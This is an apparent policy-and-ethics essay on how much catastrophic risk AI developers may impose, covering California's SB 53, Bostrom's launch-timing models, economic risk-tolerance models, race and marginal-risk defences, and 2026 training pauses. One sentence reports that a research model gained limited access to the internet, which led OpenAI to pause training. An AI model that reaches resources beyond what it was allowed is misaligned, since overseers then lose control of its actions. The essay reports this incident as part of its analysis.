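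California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It does not specify how probable a "material" risk is or forbid companies from imposing one. Large developers must publish a framework for dealing with such risks and follow it.

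OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document for the European and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it defines systemic risk by the same figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion. This is a much lower level of harm than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's older framework, but the definition still doesn't include a probability.

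Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation is unclear. The law also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a promise to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 is easier to break than a promise to take "appropriate" care.

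New York came closer to setting a real limit. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" is vague too, but a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the company's own framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

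Some campaigners are asking a court to intervene without such a statute. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs want to stop further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings show that the companies knew of the danger, but the court would still have to decide how much danger makes a business practice unfair.

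### Have developers taken a decision that belongs to the public?

Khlaaf and West object to companies and AI safety organisations setting the tolerable level of risk, which they say happens because there is no public agreement on what that level should be. They write mainly about military AI, where they think talk of a race with China has become an excuse for lower standards. They point out that elected representatives and regulators helped set limits for nuclear technology in the United States even during its arms race with the Soviet Union. They also accuse AI developers of using engineering terms such as "safety case" in ways that make them meaningless. OpenAI's admission that its safety cases are still an aspiration gives that complaint some support.

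Starr, whose view of the expert's role they endorse, worked to commercialise nuclear power and recommended limiting each person's risk of death from it to about 1 in 10,000 a year. So a technologist from an industry can propose a limit without taking the decision away from anyone, provided that a public body then accepts or rejects it. One problem with the present arrangement is that AI companies make the decisions themselves and do not propose a limit.

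The companies can reply that somebody must set limits when legislatures have not, and that a company's own limits are better than none. They also say they would welcome public rules. OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements and supports several California bills in the meantime, including one on independent safety assessments. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate.

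This reply is a reason for a company to limit itself until the law does, but it doesn't justify a lenient limit. A trustee who has to manage a child's money before a court gives instructions is expected to be careful, and the court's delay would not excuse gambling the money. Lawmakers share responsibility for the lack of a legal limit, because the European Union and California both passed laws that left companies to propose how much risk is acceptable. But a company does not need a new law to publish the probability of catastrophe it is willing to accept, and doing so would at least give the public a specific figure it could reject.

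## Can the expected benefits justify the risk?

Regulators weigh a technology's dangers against its benefits, and supporters of advanced AI expect it to cure diseases, slow ageing and make the world much richer. If they are right, even a large chance of catastrophe might be worth taking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient will die of the disease without the surgery, whereas in Russian roulette, the comparison other writers had used, a person who declines to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

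The argument has four premises:

- Without superintelligence, nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.
- Superintelligence might kill everyone, but if it goes well, people will live much longer and better lives.
- A gamble is worth taking if it raises the expected length and quality of the lives at stake.
- Beyond some point, waiting for a safer launch costs more lives than it saves.

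The conclusion is that developers may launch superintelligence while the risk is still considerable. Bostrom uses a series of models to see how much risk such premises would justify, but adds that the results alone do not support any particular policy.

### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after. If the yearly chance of death stays constant at m, a person lives another 1/m years on average. Never launching is therefore worth q₀/m₀. Launching is worth q₁/m₁ if it succeeds and nothing if it kills everyone, which has probability x. So launching is better if:

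(1 − x) · q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀, which means x < 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, so m₀ is 1/40. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 a year, and keep it there. If life became longer but no better, the limit would be 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. At that level of risk, people would exchange 40 years of life for a 3% chance of 1,400 years, which averages 42 years.

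The limit falls quickly if the medical gains are smaller. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good, it would be 67%.

### Waiting, impatience and caution

A heart patient might put off an operation until surgeons have a safer method. Waiting can also make an AI launch safer, so Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. But each year, some people die who would have benefited from an earlier launch. The best time to launch is when the added safety from waiting longer balances this loss.

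The model can also discount the future, so that a year of life counts for less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an average of 40 more years is worth about 18 years now, and an average of 1,400 is worth only about 33. Discounting alone cuts the limit in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 44%.

The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a system that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if its developers launched it today.

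| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait, no discounting | Risk at launch | Best wait, 3% discounting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

When safety research is fast, a short wait removes most of the danger. When it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is optimal in the model without discounting. But a modest discount rate changes the optimum to a wait of 29 years, so the result for slow progress is sensitive to discounting. Discounting can also favor an earlier launch if life afterward would be far better than life now, because impatient people will want it to start sooner.

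Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although their expected years of life are the same if they don't play. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year worth less than the one before. Studies in health economics suggest valuing remaining life as the number of years raised to a power of about 0.74. With the 3% discount rate, this lowers the now-or-never limit from 44% to 35%.

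In more detailed versions of the model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system directly. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can also reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should launch only when the results are good enough, rather than on a date set in advance.

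These models treat timing as something a single person could choose. Bostrom warns that in practice a badly run pause might move AI development to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computing power could build up during the pause and make later progress dangerously sudden, or a temporary ban could become permanent. The models also leave out future generations.

### Would greater wealth be enough?

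In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) examines how much risk faster economic growth could justify. Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use, and works out when people should switch it off. From what Americans will pay for safety, Jones estimates that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their average yearly consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case. The multiple rises from six as people grow richer, and they should switch the AI off when it reaches 10.

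How soon it gets there depends on a number called γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | What each doubling of consumption adds to well-being | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same as the doubling before | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | A quarter as much as the doubling before | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

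If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the risk is only five, which is below six, so people should switch the AI off immediately in all three cases. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and the results are useful mainly for showing how sharply they depend on γ.

When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. On Jones's figures, infinite consumption would raise a person's well-being only from six units to seven. Someone who could otherwise keep today's standard of living forever should therefore refuse infinite consumption if it came with more than a one in seven chance of death.

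Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because it adds more of what extinction would take away. Jones finds that if AI also reduces mortality, large risks can become worth taking even when γ is 2 or more. In Bostrom's simplest formula, doubling people's remaining years would justify a risk of up to 50%. So the case for accepting very high risks depends much more on whether AI would greatly extend life than on whether it would make people rich.

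Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach stricter conclusions about growth. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with a world in which AI has taken over the main decisions and either everyone dies at once or the economy grows by 30% a year. With a 3% discount rate, the highest tolerable risk of extinction is 45% if γ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. If γ is 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is tolerable. Growiec and Prettner think 1.5 is realistic, based on studies of how people behave, and conclude that society should accept almost no risk.

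The two smallest figures are probably much too small. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, but Jones estimated six. Using Jones's estimate in the same formula gives a tolerable risk of about 16% when γ is 1.5 and 8% when it is 2. Both are higher than the roughly 3% chance of extinction that AI experts gave in the forecasting tournament. So growth alone might justify that much risk, but only if it reached 30% a year and people had no safer way to get it.

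The same kind of calculation also supports spending heavily on safety. When γ is 1, Growiec and Prettner find it worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30% a year would make up the loss in about seven years.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes a more modest estimate using the value of a statistical life, which is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. In the United States this is about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Under most of the assumptions Jones tried, the model justifies spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are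 given no weight. A developer who skips affordable precautions cannot defend the resulting risk by pointing to the benefits of AI, because people could have had those benefits at a lower risk. The British ALARP rule rests on the same reasoning.

### What does a year of delay cost?

Developers have to decide whether to launch superintelligence now or wait longer. The 97% limit applies to a choice none of them faces, between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's basic model, when the risk is 10%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it would lower the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points.

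The model exaggerates the harm of delay because it uses a 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone. Actually, 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The two rates differ because most people alive today will die in old age, several decades from now. At the actual death rate, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 10% to about 9.4%. The best waiting times are therefore probably longer than the model's estimates.

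Superintelligence could not immediately prevent all of the 62 million deaths that occur each year, though a year's delay would be terrible if it could. Bostrom expects medical advances from slightly weaker systems to take years to get through clinical trials and reach most of the world, and some of those obstacles would remain for a superintelligence.

Medicine may also extend life without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of narrower AI systems. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to delay superintelligence by 50 years, since most people could expect to live to see it. When critics wanted this possibility to be central to the analysis, Bostrom agreed that progress against ageing would justify a longer wait but said that such progress had so far been slow. A developer who cites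 the harm from delay therefore has to show that a safer route to the same treatments would take too long.

Jones's model has the same problem, because it doesn't include the option of stopping to make the AI safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden reported that some pause was best in certain cases.

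### Do people want the extra centuries?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that most people value long life as Bostrom's model assumes. They would probably not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he expects they would find the question bizarre. He argues that overruling them because they supposedly misunderstand their own interests would be extreme paternalism.

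People might refuse the gamble because they think 70 or 80 years of life is enough. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and replies that people who hold it confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients did not think they had lived long enough. But people who refuse to give up two months for excellent health might also refuse to risk all their remaining time for it, so the study gives little support to a large gamble.

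### The people who are not yet born

Bostrom counts only people now alive, so extinction is equivalent to eight billion early deaths. Counting future people as well changes the result. With Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 100 trillion expected lives. At the current rate of deaths, that many people would die over 1.6 million years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile on this view.

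Bostrom has told critics that he does not claim counting only existing people is the correct view, and that it may be part of a more complicated one. He added that governments already care far more about their present citizens than about people who might live in thousands of years. This is true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

Even moderate concern for future generations makes a large difference. One of Bostrom's critics proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the table's case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, without discounting, this assumption would lengthen the best wait from nine years to nearly 20 and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

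Existing people also care about their families. Bostrom notes that grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but that the grandchildren may want an earlier one to save their grandparents. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be right about wishes for other people's survival, but not about the wish for a family or culture to continue, because an early launch that ends in extinction would defeat that wish.

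### The old and the young

A single average hides a sharp conflict of interest between people with few years left to live and people with many. Suppose again that the risk falls by 10% a year and nobody discounts the future. By Bostrom's formula, someone with eight years left should want to launch once the risk falls to 54%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it falls to 13%.

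Even this understates how much the young would gain by waiting. In the model, a successful launch is assumed to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People who already have that death rate would be no safer after a launch, so they would lose very little by waiting a few years for a safer system.

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst off, would favour an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But they gain only if the treatments reach them, and Bostrom leaves aside how countries and individuals would share the benefits. A poor 25-year-old farmer with no prospect of receiving the new treatments has good reason to want a later launch.

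The formula doesn't account for who dies. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. One critic objected that the formula would then approve of killing nearly everyone for the benefit of the survivors. If a launch were certain to kill 96% of people and the other 4% each lived another 1,400 years, the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56, so the formula would favor what most people would call mass murder. The surgery analogy hides this problem because a single patient takes all the risk and gets all the benefit.

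### Who may act on the answer?

Even if the benefits outweigh the risk after all these corrections, imposing it may still require the public's consent. A heart surgeon who is certain that an operation would add years to a patient's life still has no right to operate if the patient refuses. Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and finds the omission shockingly elitist. He considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum, though he does not insist that everyone agree.

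Bostrom can answer that the paper recommends no policy, and he has told critics that philosophers often work out what a position implies without endorsing it. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for haste and then disown the argument when challenged. Either way, the reply doesn't help a developer who uses the calculation to justify a launch. The developer must also assume that anyone who correctly judges a gamble to be good for other people may take it on their behalf, and nothing in the model supports that assumption.

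The premise is especially doubtful because the calculation depends so much on the risk tolerance of whoever makes it. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and their careers suggest that they are exceptionally willing to accept existential risk. In the model, someone with a γ of 0.7 would accept any risk short of certain extinction, while someone with a γ of 1.5 would refuse a risk of 1%. A chief executive with a γ of 0.7 could calculate correctly and still impose a risk that most of the people exposed to it would reject.

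## Does it matter that someone else would take the risk anyway?

AI developers often defend the risks they take by arguing that other companies or countries will build the same systems anyway, so a careful company that keeps developing AI adds little danger and may even reduce it. If so, the benefits of AI would have to justify only the chance of catastrophe that one company adds, rather than the whole chance.

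Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest statement of this defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that a careful company can lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that a decision not to build AI might be one that "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

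These statements mix three claims. The first is that if a company withdrew, it would make no difference, because rivals would take its place. The second is that a safer company displaces a more dangerous one. The third is that being among the leaders lets a company influence its rivals and the rules governments adopt.

### Acts that seem to make no difference

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would take it otherwise. Glover also imagined 100 hungry bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, yet the whole village goes without lunch. Glover answered that if a harm takes 100 such acts, each act causes a hundredth of it,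 so a bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 bowls does as much harm as one who steals a whole lunch.

That argument covers small harms that add up, but the scientist's excuse is that the same weapons would exist either way. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit considers a similar case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong because neither made a difference to whether he died. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

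Suppose that five AI companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe that kills everyone. The total risk is 9.6%, almost ten times the risk the taxi driver proposed. If one company disappeared, the total would fall to 7.8%, which would prevent about 148 million expected deaths. That company can claim to add little risk only if it assumes that its rivals would take over its customers and staff and run more risk as a result.

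Suppose that if one company stopped, the others would take the risk anyway, and the total would fall only from 9.6% to 9.5%. Each of the five can then truthfully say that it adds 0.1 percentage points. But these additions total only 0.5 points, which leaves 9.1 points that no company takes responsibility for, although the whole risk would disappear if all five stopped. On Parfit's view, the five impose the 9.6% together, and none of them can excuse itself by citing the other four.

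An April 2026 forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each company should add at least a tenth to a third of the total risk. A reply correctly objects that this does not hold if each developer is very dangerous, but the arithmetic makes the defence that someone else would take the risk anyway look worse. The table shows how much risk the fifth company adds if all five are equally dangerous and nobody replaces a company that leaves.

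| Each company's chance of causing a catastrophe | Total risk with four companies | Total risk with five | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 1.8 points |
| 20% | 59% | 67% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 94% | 97% | 3.1 points |
| 80% | 99.84% | 99.97% | 0.13 points |

If each company's rivals are as reckless as it is, a company with an 80% chance of killing everyone adds less risk than one with a 2% chance. So adding little risk can't by itself make a company's conduct acceptable.

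On Parfit's view, the five companies act wrongly together, but this doesn't settle what one of them should do when the other four will not stop. If leaving would change nothing, it would save nobody. Still, a hired killer is to blame even if a second killer would otherwise have done the job. We would judge the killer differently only if taking the job was a way to protect the victim. Likewise, a developer needs to show that it makes things better, not just no worse.

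### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Companies apply the same reasoning to individual models when they assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing systems and tools already pose. This is often sensible. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues, a freely downloadable model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already do cheaply with other tools. Its safeguards can be lighter than those for a model that can do more than anything already available. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI.

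The answer depends on what the risk is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's model. According to Google DeepMind's framework, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

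Suppose that before modern AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people was 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a company may release a model if it raises the current chance, including any risk added by earlier models, by no more than a tenth. If five companies each release five models that raise it by the full tenth, the chance rises almost elevenfold, to about 1 in 900 a year, even though every release complies with the rule. If the companies had to keep the total chance within a tenth of the original level, they could have released only the first model.

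Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which the total risk grows without anyone noticing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which kind of baseline they use. Raman and colleagues think it is wrong to compare a new model with every other available model, because some widespread models already lack adequate safeguards. The problem gets worse if a company also counts systems it expects competitors to build. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then be reckless because it expects the others to be.

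European transport regulators use a similar comparison more safely when they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. A new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model can add to the danger from models that people have already downloaded. Regulators have also examined the old railway's safety record, while a competitor's AI model may pose a risk that nobody has justified to the public.

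Under a fixed baseline, a company might have to withhold a useful model even though criminals could get the same help elsewhere. This is a fair reason to use marginal risk when choosing safeguards for one model, but not when deciding how much risk the whole industry may impose.

### Is the safer company really displacing a worse one?

A careful company makes the world safer only if it takes business, staff or influence from more dangerous companies without speeding up the race too much. Suppose the other companies would pose a 10% risk if it didn't exist. If its example lowers their risk to 8% and it adds an independent 1% risk of its own, the total falls to 8.9%. If competition with it raises their risk to 11% instead, the total rises to 11.9%. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, so the evidence for either case is indirect.

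The published frameworks support the claim only weakly. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's highest, but if Anthropic closed and its customers moved to OpenAI, they would be using a company whose framework got almost the same grade. Amodei says that incidents similar to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The argument about authoritarian powers also works only if American companies can keep their lead. Amodei says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies, and a stolen model would end that lead at once. Khlaaf and West add that rushing insecure AI into military systems and infrastructure could expose the United States to attack by its adversaries. So a company that builds quickly but guards its models badly may help the authoritarian governments it fears.

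### What happened when companies slowed down

If any company that slows down will soon lose its place, careful companies may have little choice but to keep up. Events in 2026 offer a limited test of this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Sam Altman's statement that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a slowdown, which Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) describes as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September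 to 1 October, after finding that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. Amodei announced that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model (reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay, which Amodei called very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

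Both companies stayed at the front of the field after these pauses, and investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially since Amodei announced other things that day. But the companies can no longer say that a few weeks of restraint would be ruinous.

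The pauses were also small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an AI Futures Project forecast that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the forecast does not show what would happen if the company stopped altogether. It also does not measure the value of better security, which could be considerable even if the delay did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

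Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85.

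Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that American companies usually lead Chinese ones by only 6 to 12 months. The United States therefore can't gain that much time and keep its lead unless China slows down too. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, which would make an international agreement even more necessary.

### Does leadership buy influence?

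Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from Amodei, who has a large stake in the answer. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

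The record in 2026 is mixed on whether one company's caution raises its rivals' standards. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and a White House accord later called for similar steps across the industry. But OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures, not Anthropic's example, and came before Anthropic's delay. Competition has also lowered Anthropic's standards, since the company cited less careful rivals in February when it dropped its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels. The policy writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

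### What the defence requires of those who use it

A company that takes a risk only because its rivals do should be willing to stop if they stop. It can show this by publicly offering to stop and stating which companies would have to join, what they would all stop doing and how outsiders could check. The company would lose little if its rivals refused, and if they accepted, it would get the outcome it says it wants.

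Companies have moved towards such offers but have not quite made one. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, in which the leading laboratories would all take part and prove that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the proposal as short on specifics and quotes a mathematician, Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that it is a genuine call to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

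Amodei still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible because others would continue, rivals are part of the reason Anthropic takes the risk. But if a pause would be undesirable even if everyone joined, Anthropic is taking the risk for the benefits, and those benefits must justify all of it. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

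If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Each would then be tempted to break a promise to slow down, so promises may not be enough without enforcement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. Competition law may also hinder agreements between companies, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes legislation and regulatory guidance to let them coordinate on safety.

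Anyone who uses the race to justify taking risks should therefore support binding limits, including limits that would stop their own next model. Amodei's legislative proposals do part of this, since they would let the government block the release and internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Under that plan, a company could use its rivals to justify taking risks only after a serious attempt to stop them had failed.

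## Does exposing people to risk without asking wrong them?

Arguments about AI's benefits, or about what rivals would do, concern whether the risk is worth taking. Someone exposed to that risk could accept every figure in those arguments and still object that developers had no right to gamble with another person's life, even if no catastrophe ever followed.

### A risk that comes to nothing

Beth drives home drunk, swerves and narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, who never notices her. Rowe uses this case in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* to ask what complaint Adam could have. Philosophers call the risk Beth imposed a pure risk because it caused no injury, fear or inconvenience. Many of them think Beth wronged Adam, even though his life went exactly as it would have if she had taken a taxi.

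The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people's duties depend on the actual facts, including facts they could not have known. On this view, if Beth's car was never going to hit Adam, it is hard to see which duty to him she broke. But people can't use this standard to decide what to do, and under it a taxi driver who jumps the bridge and happens to land safely would also have done nothing wrong.

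Stephen Perry, a legal philosopher, denies that a risk is itself a harm. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) explains his argument with the example of men who breathe a toxin at work. About 25% of them will develop a severe lung disease, but only men with certain bodily traits are vulnerable. The 25% figure describes the group and our ignorance about which men have those traits, so the risk does not harm a man who was never going to fall ill. By the same reasoning, if an AI system was never going to kill anyone, the estimated 3% risk from it did not harm anyone.

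Perry nevertheless thinks that imposing a risk can infringe people's rights, because their basic interest in not being harmed is so important that they have a further interest in keeping it secure. Placani goes further in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, arguing that intentionally imposing a risk on someone without their consent can both wrong and harm them. Bowen (2022) replies in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that risks are harmful in at most a small range of cases, so harm can't explain why they matter morally. Maheshwari's *On the harm of imposing risk of harm* reaches a similar conclusion.

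John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, pointed out in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012) that writers on negligence had overlooked why exposing others to risk needs justifying at all. His answer is that risk takes away safe options. A hidden trap in a field removes the option of walking safely across that spot, even for someone who never steps there. Beth removed some of Adam's safe options too, since one step off the kerb might have killed him.

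In a review for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, Kenneth Simons doubts that imposing risk on people is wrong mainly because it takes away their options. If a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient, it could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does. None of the patient's choices has become less safe, yet the surgeon has put the patient's life in danger. The risk of extinction from AI is similar because people can't reduce it by staying at home, so lost options explain little of what might be wrong with imposing it.

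A simpler explanation is that Beth risked Adam's life to drive home and could not have given him a good reason for it. That was true when she started the car, whether or not the risk counts as a harm. This explanation also allows for risks that people can justify to those they endanger, such as an ambulance driver's.

### A right that would forbid cooking

If people can wrong others by endangering them, everyone seems to have a right not to be put at risk. A right against every risk would forbid driving, cooking and most of what people do, because even a careful driver might hit a child and someone frying an egg in a block of flats might start a fire. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, which Robert Nozick raised in 1974.

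One reply is that exposing someone to a risk of death violates their rights only if the probability exceeds some threshold. Nozick thought that defenders of rights had no way to set this threshold. In their tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, and if no harm is too small to count, it is unclear why some probabilities would be. Hansson grants that a small chance of a great harm differs from a small harm, but agrees that a theory of rights doesn't determine where the threshold should lie. Thomson added that any threshold would be vague.

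Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines the threshold and the alternative of letting people infringe a right against risk if they pay compensation. Holm finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to such a right unless someone can adequately explain the threshold.

Regulators use thresholds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, limits the risk of death for a member of the public to 1 in 10,000 a year. But it derived that figure from the risks of dangerous jobs, which gives no reason to think that a risk of 1 in 9,000 would violate someone's rights when 1 in 11,000 would not. Used alone, a threshold also permits a pointless risk just below the line and forbids a life-saving one just above it.

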